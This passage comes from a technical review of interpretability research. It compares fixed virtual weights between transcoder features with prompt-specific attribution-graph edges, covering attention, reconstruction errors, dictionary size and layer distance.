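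Attention weights are never negative, so each head's contribution has the same sign as its per-head weight. When heads have per-head weights of opposite signs, the sign of the whole edge also depends on how much attention each head gives. Suppose a second head has a per-head weight of −0.6 for the same two features. If the first head's attention weight is 0.4 and the second's is 0.02, the edge is 1.44. Swapping the two attention weights changes the edge to −1.13, even though the activation and the fixed weights stay the same.

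The per-head weight would be proportional to the virtual weight if the OV matrix only copied its input, but heads can also transform what they move. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". They found that a limited set of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. There is no reason to expect the virtual weights between those features to match what the heads do.

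### Why a weight for every head helps only partly

Researchers could compute a weight for every pair of features at every attention head. Ameisen and colleagues say these weights are useful only to someone who also understands what determines where each head attends, and that they leave out compositions of heads.

In a composition, one head moves the source's output to an intermediate position and a later head moves it on to the target. For a route through head $h$ and then head $g$, the fixed part of the contribution is $e_t^{\top} O_g O_h\, d_s$. Each intermediate position contributes one term, which is this fixed part times the source's activation and two attention weights. A table of single-head weights includes none of these terms. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features.

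One way around the first limitation is to replace attention with its average over text, much as ERA does with activations. Turner, Wu and Batson do something similar in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. When they compute Fisher effectiveness for a token's route through a head, they use the head's total attention to that token as the source's activation. Pruning by this score worked better than pruning by raw weight size for routes through attention too, so a large per-head weight is also a poor sign of average importance. But the score depends on the text used to estimate it, and a head that attends strongly to a token only in rare contexts can have a low average.

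### A feature that needs both paths

One feature in the one-layer model fires strongly only on newline tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated declaration blocks, such as the member lists common in Java, TypeScript and C# code.

The direct weights into this feature are misleading. The largest positive ones come from positions, as if the feature responded to how far into the text a token is. The weight from the newline token is one of many weak positive weights. Whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, although the feature fires weakly on some of them.

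The position weights matter little because position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 contexts and found a regression slope of −0.993 between them, with an $r^2$ of 0.912. These figures imply that the sum of the two inputs has a standard deviation about three tenths that of either input alone. At its largest, the sum supplies only about 30% of the input required for the feature to fire.

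The position weights therefore predict the feature poorly, even though they predict their own residual-direct contributions perfectly. A comparison limited to those contributions would show complete agreement and would not reveal the cancellation.

Apart from position, the feature's input comes directly from the current token and, through attention, from tokens in the context. Newline and whitespace tokens attend to similar tokens in code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. The two cases differ in their direct weights, which are strongly negative for whitespace tokens, so the feature fires on whitespace only with much more input through attention.

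The following numbers are invented, with an activation threshold of 1.

| Current token | Position, direct | Position, through attention | Token, direct | Tokens, through attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in a declaration block | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Space in the same block | 2.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Newline in ordinary prose | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

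Only the newline in the declaration block activates the feature. The two direct columns sum to 2.1 for both newlines, so based on the direct path alone, the feature should also fire on newlines in prose. The two attention columns sum to −0.3 in the declaration block, so based on attention alone, the feature should never fire there. If the position inputs are left out, attention supplies 1.5 to both the newline and the space, and the feature should fire on both. When both paths are included, a newline needs 0.7 from tokens through attention to activate the feature and a space needs 2.3, so 1.5 is enough for the newline but not for the space.

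Turner and colleagues chose this one feature as an illustration, and they do not report how common such cancellation is. The example still shows that adding up fixed weights from only one path can give the wrong answer, even in a single-layer model.

### What a prompt graph leaves out

Because an attribution graph treats attention weights as constants, it cannot explain them. On some prompts, this omits the most important step.

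Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output, so it attributes the prediction to the earlier "Sally". The usual explanation for such behavior is an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here the head would attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph does not represent that match.

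The omission is worse when the mechanism is harder to guess. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces the answer to features on the letter B in the question, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that appear to fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial, but the graph omitted their role in directing attention.

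A word can also have a large influence on the output even when its edges in the graph are small. When the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend. If global scores were compared with prompt attributions, a score that ranked such a word highly would count as wrong because the attributions treat the word as unimportant.

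Newer graphs have the same gap. *DifFRACT* still freezes attention and describes tracing it to features as a separate, harder problem.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain attention. Before a head computes its attention weights, it gives each position a score. The score depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, where the head writes its output, and the key position, which it may attend to. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two streams and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix, then

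$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $i$ runs over features active at the query position, $j$ runs over features active at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their decoder vectors. The score therefore has much the same form as a residual-direct contribution, except that a fixed weight now multiplies two activations. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 such terms.

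For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names on the key side of the relevant heads, the model switched to generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to cause this switch, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. If so, the effect of one head's weights depends on how other heads respond.

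On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention scores, and steering these features changed the model's answer. The heads seem to have a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

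In another example, attention determines which fixed connections are used. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" activate a feature for plausible properties in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second. The source features differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different results. The edges also pass through different heads. Pairings of banana and yellow features raise the scores of one set of heads and lower those of the other, while pairings of banana and red features do the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

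The fixed weights contain some information about this behavior. Interactions between features through the query-key matrix tend to be positive for heads that detect a match and negative for heads that detect a mismatch. The same pattern appears in the matrices' eigenvalues, which can be computed without features or prompts. These results are a promising sign that some attention behavior can be read from weights, but Kamath and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had already traced the prompts.

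### From scores to attention

The head converts scores to attention weights with the softmax function, so each position's weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. Even an exact account of one score therefore does not determine its attention weight. If one position has a score of 2 and the only other position has a score of 0, the first receives an attention weight of 0.88. If the other score is 4, the first position's weight falls to 0.12, although its own score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important reasons why a head did *not* attend somewhere.

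A change in attention may also have no effect. Turner and colleagues derive that a query-key weight's effect is proportional to the difference between what the head would move from the favored position and the average of what it currently moves. If every position would supply the same information, redirecting attention among them changes nothing, however large the weight.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account directly for the competition among positions for attention. Their method splits the output of each earlier component along directions taken from the head's query-key matrix. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time, recomputing the softmax over all positions, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They applied it to sentences that mention two people, where the model must name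 the one who receives something.

The causes of attention varied even within this task. In GPT-2, they depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. Across four languages, the model reused many of the same components, but the information passed between them was often specific to the language. These experiments didn't use transcoder features, but they suggest that a ranking of query-key weights fitted to one phrasing of a task could fail on another, because different parts of the same matrix would matter.

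*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) compares fixed and data-based scores more directly. It describes features of attention outputs in GPT-2 small with rules, such as one that predicts a feature will fire on "then" if "If" came earlier. Each rule needs a pair of features, one on the key side and one on the query side. Choosing the pairs by gradients gave higher recall with fewer pairs than choosing them by weights. The test concerned when features fire, not how large prompt attributions are. Like the results for residual-direct connections, though, it suggests that fixed weights are a better guide when combined with information about actual text.

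To avoid tracing chains of heads, Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that an edge never passes through more than one attention layer. They had tried transcoder-like replacements for attention, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. The graphs built with sparse autoencoders explain attention better, but they lose the fixed weights that made transcoders attractive, because sparse autoencoders don't replace the MLPs.

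*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) kept the transcoders and also replaced the attention layers with sparse units. In a two-layer model, this produced a clear graph for induction. The model was too limited to yield interesting graphs involving transcoder features, so the result doesn't show how well the combination works where MLPs matter.

### Reducing the number of routes

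*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* fine-tunes a model to use less attention, rather than explaining the attention it already has. Each key–query pair in each head gets a gate that is either open or closed. Training opens as few gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a target. For GPT-2, the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model, and 0.22% of the pairs remained active on average.

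The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 and examined ten pruned attribution graphs. To reach 90% of an edge's cumulative attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense model. A path through two heads counts toward the scores of both, so the head scores don't necessarily add up to the edge's attribution.

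On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the output "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the dense model. All five read from the token "large" and wrote to the final position in parallel. Most of this connection is therefore a short sum, where each term is the product of a source activation, an attention weight and a per-head weight. A table of single-head weights would be much more useful here than in the dense model.

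Someone would still have to predict the five attention weights. In this example, the keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", and the queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. The per-head weights from "large" to "small" don't contain this information, so they can't be used to predict whether the heads would attend to "large" in a sentence that doesn't ask for an opposite. The results also come from a retrained model, so they show that GPT-2 can do similar work through fewer routes, but not that the original model's many routes were unimportant.

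### The missing measurement

None of this work shows how much of a typical feature's input comes through attention, and searches found no measurement of this elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues divide each edge between features in adjacent layers into attention, MLP and residual terms, but they don't report the terms' relative sizes. Those sizes would not answer the question for transcoders, because the MLP terms depend on the prompt.

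Existing graphs could provide a partial answer. Every edge between two different token positions is entirely attention-direct, so the sum of those edges' absolute values is a lower bound on the absolute amount that attention carries between features. Pruning can only reduce this sum, so the bound also holds for pruned graphs. Edges within one position would still require the second backward pass described earlier.

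## Reconstruction errors and dictionary size

Error nodes in an attribution graph represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they can supply much of a target's input. A transcoder with a larger dictionary (more features) leaves smaller errors, but its features are also rarer and more specific, which could make fixed weights worse at predicting prompt-specific attributions.

### What an error node does to the comparison

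Let $\epsilon$ be the error vector at one layer, at the target's position. Ignoring normalization, it contributes $\epsilon \cdot e_t$ to the target through the residual stream. Unlike a feature's decoder vector, an error vector can change direction between prompts, so no fixed weight connects it to the target. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can show that an error raised the target, but not what produced the error.

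Rank agreement doesn't measure how much of a target's input comes from error nodes, because it compares only connections between features. Suppose three features contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a target and an error node contributes 6. If the virtual weights rank the three features correctly, the Spearman correlation is 1, even though the features supply only a seventh of the input.

The missing inputs are probably also atypical. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test of sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active. If transcoders behave similarly, rare concepts will tend to be left in the errors. Activation averages are hardest to estimate for rare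 features, so omitting those features could make ERA and TWERA look more accurate than they are.

### Prompts where errors dominate

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and mixing the capitals, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features later in the prompt. They note that the prompt is unlike ordinary text, which a transcoder handles better. Because so few features were active on the scrambled tokens, a global score would have almost nothing to rank there.

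Errors also matter on ordinary text. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model runs without error correction, its most likely next token matches the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test includes only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

A preliminary study of Gemma-2-2B examined how reconstruction errors contribute to a simple grammatical task. In a sentence that begins "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls". The study used sparse autoencoders, so its error nodes contain what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which may differ from what a transcoder would miss. The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their dataset averages in all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the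 full model's preference for the correct verb and 0 is the result of replacing every node with its average.

The researchers had guessed that the errors were intermediate steps toward a single layer-18 feature for plural subjects. Restoring that feature alone had no effect, but restoring 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 raised performance to about 0.8, and restoring as few as three features from layers 16 to 21 brought performance back completely. Much of the information in the errors therefore seems to reach the output through later features. An edge from an earlier feature to one of these later features could then be only a minor part of the later feature's input, even if the virtual weight predicts that edge well. The experiment doesn't rule out that the errors affect the output directly and the restored features merely compensate.

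### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure the role of errors with two scores, both based on the absolute, rescaled edges they use for influence. The completeness score, defined earlier, is the influence-weighted average fraction of a node's input that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* writes it as

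$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e} \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of scaled edges, $t$ is the output logit and $e$ runs over the token embeddings. The powers of $\hat{A}$ add up paths of every length.

In a hypothetical graph, the logit receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature receives half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score averages the non-error shares, 0.8 and 0.5, with a weight of 1 for the logit and 0.8 for the feature, which gives 0.67. The replacement score is lower because it multiplies the shares instead of averaging them.

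In the table in *Circuit Tracing*, the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer transcoders with the same number of features have scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Each row links to a graph for the same prompt, about telephone interviews with a patent examiner, so these are probably scores for that prompt rather than averages.

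The two kinds of transcoder have nearly the same completeness, so most of the difference in replacement probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If every step lost the same fraction to errors, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the values in the table. This rough check suggests that the large gap in replacement scores is weak evidence about single connections. Completeness is the more relevant score for comparing virtual weights with edges.

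The completeness and replacement scores both differ from a direct share. A feature that receives all its input from other tokens through attention could have a completeness of 1 and a direct share of 0. The replacement score also combines many steps, while a direct share describes the input to one target.

The scores are also hard to compare across papers. *CLT-Forge* reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but these are different models with different transcoders. Pruning lowers the scores because pruned nodes count as errors. On one acronym prompt, stricter pruning reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, displays scores with the same names that count only the features a user has grouped in a smaller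 graph. Those scores partly measure how much the user chose to include.

### What researchers have measured about size

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model. Reconstruction error fell as size increased, to about 11.5% for the largest, while the number of active features per token stayed roughly constant. Completeness and replacement also improved, with diminishing returns, as did two automated measures of feature interpretability. But the larger transcoders trained for longer, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

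*Cross-Layer TopK* isolates the effect of size better. Its cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, had between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer. They all trained on the same amount of text and kept exactly 360 features active per token. Each doubling of size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the tested range, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. These experiments did not compare graph scores across sizes.

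The same paper argues that the 2025 results cannot separate the effect of dictionary size from that of sparsity. This criticism is fair for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoders, where the number of active features fell as size increased, but it applies less to the 18-layer model.

Larger dictionaries also had drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew. Researchers call this feature splitting, where several specific features replace one general feature.

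A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. For example, a feature for U.S. cities might not fire on New York because a separate New York feature fires instead. The general feature's virtual weights would then suggest a contribution that never appears on prompts about New York. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a benchmark of sparse autoencoders in which increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for every type but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka, which is designed to learn general features alongside specific ones.

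Larger dictionaries were also slightly less faithful under intervention. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the original model and the error-corrected replacement model, then compared the downstream changes. For the largest dictionaries, the changes matched a little less well in direction and also less well in magnitude, in addition to a general decline over layers. This result concerns the effects of perturbations, so it doesn't show that virtual weights rank prompt attributions less accurately in large dictionaries.

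### What rarer features imply

No published study appears to have measured rank agreement at several dictionary sizes. The effects described here are inferences from how often features fire.

In the 10-million-feature dictionary, two average features that fire independently would fire together about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens, as calculated earlier. In a 300,000-feature dictionary with the same number of active features per token, they would fire together about 13 times. A test that counts a virtual weight as used if its features ever fire together would therefore count most unrelated pairs as used in the small dictionary, but few in the large one. Comparing the fraction of unused weights across dictionary sizes requires correcting for this.

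Feature splitting could also produce large unused weights unrelated to crowding in the residual stream. Suppose a source and a target fire together on 500 tokens of a sample, and a larger dictionary splits each into ten features with the same encoder and decoder vectors as the original. All 100 new pairs then have the original virtual weight. If each new source fires with only one of the new targets, ten pairs fire together on 50 tokens each and the other 90 never do. A researcher might mistake those 90 weights for accidents of superposition, when they are copies of a real connection. In practice, split features would have somewhat different vectors, but some of the unused weights in the 18-layer model could arise this way.

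If each new source can fire with any of the new targets, the 500 tokens are instead spread over all 100 pairs, which leaves five tokens per pair. An average over five tokens has about ten times the standard error of an average over 500, so reaching the original precision would take 100 times as much text. This makes ERA and TWERA less reliable unless the sample grows with the dictionary. Raw virtual weights don't depend on a sample, but a larger dictionary has more accidental weights, which make the meaningful ones harder to identify. Going from 300,000 to 10 million features multiplies the number of pairs by about 1,100.

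Specific features could also make the averages more useful. A general feature may fire weakly in some contexts and strongly in others, so its average activation is a poor guide to how strongly it fires on any one prompt. If a larger dictionary splits it into specific features that each fire at a fairly constant strength, the averages could predict attributions better, given enough text to estimate them. Agreement could therefore rise or fall with dictionary size, so it has to be measured.

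### Comparing sizes fairly

A fair comparison of dictionaries would use the same model, prompts, amount of training text and number of active features per token. The number of active features matters because activating more of them can improve graph scores even when reconstruction is poor. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four rules for choosing the active features. It used the same 100 prompts and cross-layer transcoders of the same size for each rule.

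| Rule for choosing active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Thresholds estimated from training batches | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version reconstructed the MLP outputs worst but had the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes the high score to the version's larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence.

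MLP neurons are the extreme case because a graph built from all of them leaves nothing out and so has a replacement score of 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes. With only 10–100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but another family of transcoders, which keeps a fixed number of features active, did not. A high score without a limit on active features is therefore weak evidence that the features are good.

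A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many features are in use. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, 41% of the JumpReLU features had not fired in about 8 million tokens, versus about 3% in the version that chose the top 360. A test should report how many features are live.

Equivalent targets are hard to find in different dictionaries. Output logits are the simplest choice because they are the same for every dictionary. For targets inside the model, a researcher can compare groups of related features as well as single features. Ameisen and colleagues often group features by hand. In one acronym prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. The researchers found no automatic method that worked for all the groupings they needed. In a test of global scores, researchers should fix the groups before seeing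 the attributions, because choosing them afterward could inflate the agreement.

Summing scores over a group of features can inflate raw virtual weights. If one source feature splits into two that never fire together and share its decoder vector, their ERAs into a given target sum to the original ERA, but their raw virtual weights sum to twice the original, even though the connection is no stronger. Averaging the raw weights avoids this. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much agreement improves just because adding up several features smooths out their differences.

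For scores that use activation averages, the test should first use the same text sample for every dictionary, then repeat the comparison with larger samples. If agreement for the large dictionary keeps rising as the sample grows, the small sample accounted for some of the disagreement.

Finally, each rank correlation should have an error share beside it, which is the absolute contributions from error nodes divided by those from features and error nodes together. The error share is best reported by target layer because errors vary greatly with depth. When every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base had ten active features, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer.

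Counting reconstruction errors can change which dictionary size looks better. Suppose the ten highest-scoring connections into a target supply 70% of the feature contributions in a small dictionary and 60% in a large one. The small dictionary seems to have the better ranking. But if errors make up 40% of the target's input in the small dictionary and 20% in the large one, the same connections supply 42% of the whole input in the small dictionary and 48% in the large one.

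## Layer distance

Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for the residual-direct contribution of a source feature in layer 3 is the same whether the target is in layer 4 or layer 17, because later layers add to the stream without changing what the source wrote there. That part of an edge is therefore just as exact at long distances. But a distant target can receive the source's output through many more attention routes, and more layers have written to the stream it reads. Either effect could make virtual weights a poorer guide to whole edges. Searches found no published curve of direct share or rank agreement against layer distance, so it is unknown whether agreement falls with distance.

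### Counting the routes

Suppose we use a per-layer transcoder for a model with eight heads per layer, where each MLP reads the residual stream after its own layer's attention sublayer. If the target is one layer after the source, only the target layer's attention sublayer lies between them. The source's output can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the eight heads, so the edge has nine path terms. At distance three, there are three attention sublayers and 9³ = 729 terms. Of these, 24 pass through one head, 192 through two and 512 through three. The last is the residual-direct term, which exists only if the source and target share a token position.

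In the Pythia models, attention heads in the target's own layer don't contribute, so every edge between adjacent layers has only one path, which runs directly through the residual stream. At a distance of three layers, there are 81 paths.

These counts don't measure the sizes of the terms. Suppose the residual-direct term at distance three is 1.0. If the other 728 terms each have an absolute value of 0.0001, they add up to at most about 0.07. At 0.01 each, they would add up to about 7.3 if they all had the same sign, but typically only about 0.27 if their signs were random. A route through three heads also multiplies three attention weights, none of which can exceed 1, so many of the longest routes may be negligible.

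One example shows that a long-range virtual weight can still be informative. In the case study of the word "all", *Circuit Insights* found three connections in both the fixed weights and the prompt graph, and they span 2, 4 and 18 layers. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, so the longest connection has about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ path terms.

In a cross-layer transcoder, the outputs of a feature's later decoders cross fewer attention sublayers to reach a target. In the earlier invented example, the source reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6. The source's layer-3 decoder has 729 routes to the target, its layer-4 decoder has 81 and its layer-5 decoder has 9. One route from each decoder is residual-direct, and the contributions of these three routes sum to the source's activation times the virtual weight.

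| Distance | Per-layer: all terms | Per-layer: residual-direct | Cross-layer: all terms | Cross-layer: residual-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 81 | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| 3 | 729 | 1 | 819 | 3 |
| 6 | 531,441 | 1 | 597,870 | 6 |

The cross-layer transcoder has slightly more terms in total, so the count alone doesn't favor it. Which layers the source feature mostly writes to matters more. If most of the edge comes from the layer-5 decoder, that part has crossed only one attention sublayer, although the features are three layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues report that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. Two connections with the same layer distance can therefore depend on attention to very different degrees.

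### Growth of the residual stream

In many models, the norm of the residual stream (its length as a vector) grows exponentially over the layers. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model and cite earlier observations in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Because normalization divides by the stream's size, a contribution of fixed size makes up less of the normalized input to later layers. For example, if the norm grew by 5% per layer, the denominator would be about 2.1 times as large 16 layers after the source as one layer after it.

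Raw virtual weights are therefore guaranteed to rank one source's residual-direct contributions correctly only when all the targets are in the same layer. When the targets are in different layers, ranking by raw weight tends to place distant targets too high.

When several sources feed one target, they share its denominator, but growth in the residual stream can still affect their ranking. Later MLPs have to write larger vectors to have the same relative effect on the stream. If training fixes every decoder vector at length one, the extra size has to come from the activations, which raw virtual weights leave out. For example, an early source with an activation of 2 and a late source with an activation of 4 might both have a virtual weight of 0.3, but contribute 0.6 and 1.2. ERA and TWERA can correct for this because they include average activations. Some of their advantage over raw weights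 could therefore disappear when all the sources are at the same distance from the target.

Growth doesn't determine whether the direct share falls with distance, because contributions through attention have their own scaling. Heads also normalize their inputs, and OV matrices can differ in size between layers.

### Long-range weights that stand for several steps

Ameisen and colleagues repeat a conjecture that the residual stream grows because a layer can drown out old information by writing new information at a larger scale, instead of erasing the old information. To keep using old information, the model then has to amplify it repeatedly. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a chain of similar features in successive layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it as a single feature that writes to all of those layers.

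This makes paths shorter. The average path lengths given earlier, 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones, come from a prompt that draws an analogy between capitals and countries. Over 18 layers, each step covers roughly eight layers with the cross-layer transcoder and five with the per-layer ones, so the cross-layer graph relies more on long-range connections.

When the cross-layer transcoder collapses the seven-step Copenhagen chain, it leaves out an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph for that prompt. There, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph is easier to read and avoids the risk that one missing link will break a long chain. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work through such a chain, the cross-layer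 transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

A strong virtual weight between an early feature and a late one may represent several steps in the original model. The weight sums over decoders that reproduce the outputs of successive MLPs, and in the original model one MLP's output may have helped cause the next one's. Interventions could also count a feature's effect more than once if they added its decoder vector to the residual stream at every layer, so Ameisen and colleagues set the MLP outputs to precomputed values.

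Training can reward such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty for the cross-layer transcoders rises with each feature's activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors, up to a fixed maximum per feature. One feature that writes strongly to seven layers can therefore add no more than that maximum to the penalty, while seven separate features can add up to seven times as much. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step ones that matches its behavior. This result shows that matching outputs don't rule out such a replacement, but a toy model can't show how often it happens in language models.

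Virtual weights and edges use the same decoders, so their rankings could agree very well at long distances even where the original model has no direct connection.

### Perturbations several layers downstream

The perturbation tests mentioned under dictionary size also show how the match between the replacement model and the original changes across layers. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed one token position at a time by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or altering an upstream feature. They froze attention patterns in both models.

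One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have this error. The change in the replacement model was therefore probably about the right size at first, and most of the error was in its direction.

The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The match in direction declined gradually, while the errors in magnitude could become extreme. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in magnitude, since they can't adjust when the stream changes size. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as cross-layer ones and had a lower squared error after one layer. After several layers, however, errors built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer version,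 perhaps because its paths are longer.

These tests compare the replacement model with the original, so the decline is a reason to trust long chains of edges less as descriptions of the original model, however well the virtual weights predict each edge. The decline is not evidence that virtual weights rank distant edges less accurately, because the tests do not compare those fixed weights with prompt attributions.

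### Coupling between adjacent layers

Some measurements of fixed weights exist for adjacent layers, the shortest distance. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) multiplied one layer's decoders by the next layer's encoders in eight language models and measured the share of a source feature's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest targets. Depending on the model, this share was 27–31% for per-layer transcoders and 32–36% for cross-layer ones.

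That is a high concentration, because each source in GPT-2 Small has 12,288 possible targets in the next layer, and the top five would hold about 0.2% of the total if the vectors pointed in random directions. Strong connections between adjacent layers are therefore unlikely to result from random geometry alone in these dictionaries, which are much smaller than the largest one for the 18-layer model. But Kaneko and colleagues describe the product as potential coupling rather than an exact causal contribution, because it ignores which features an input activates. They didn't compare it with prompt attributions. In their test of output preservation, the per-layer transcoder also predicts the whole residual stream after a layer rather than just the MLP output, so some strong connections may link a feature to its continuation in the next layer.

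A second measurement used regression to predict the next layer's pre-activations from the current layer's. Averaged over the eight models, the regression explained 35% of the variance for per-layer transcoders and 39% for cross-layer ones. A control that treated the next layer's residual stream as identical to the current one explained 32%. Much of this predictability therefore seems to come from how little the stream changes between adjacent layers. The regression also fits its own coefficients, so it doesn't test the virtual weights.

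Kaneko and colleagues propose a method that trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. They used it to follow strong connections between adjacent layers in GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. If ordinary transcoder features differ as much, an average curve over layer distance could hide large differences between them.

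### Testing agreement by distance

A direct test would use one model, one set of held-out prompts, and both types of transcoder, matched on their numbers of total and active features. For each target, a researcher would group the sources by layer distance and split each edge into its residual-direct and attention-direct parts. The direct share at each distance is the residual-direct part divided by the total contribution of features and errors at that distance, including those at other token positions. Rank agreement should use only sources at the target's own position, since virtual weights don't affect edges from other positions.

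Each distance bin should contain the same number of pairs per target. Otherwise, chance alone could produce a trend, because a random ranking gets a higher top-*k* overlap in a smaller bin. The bins should also match in how often and how strongly the sources fire. If activations varied little among nearby sources but widely among distant ones, raw weights would rank the nearby sources better even if distance had no effect.

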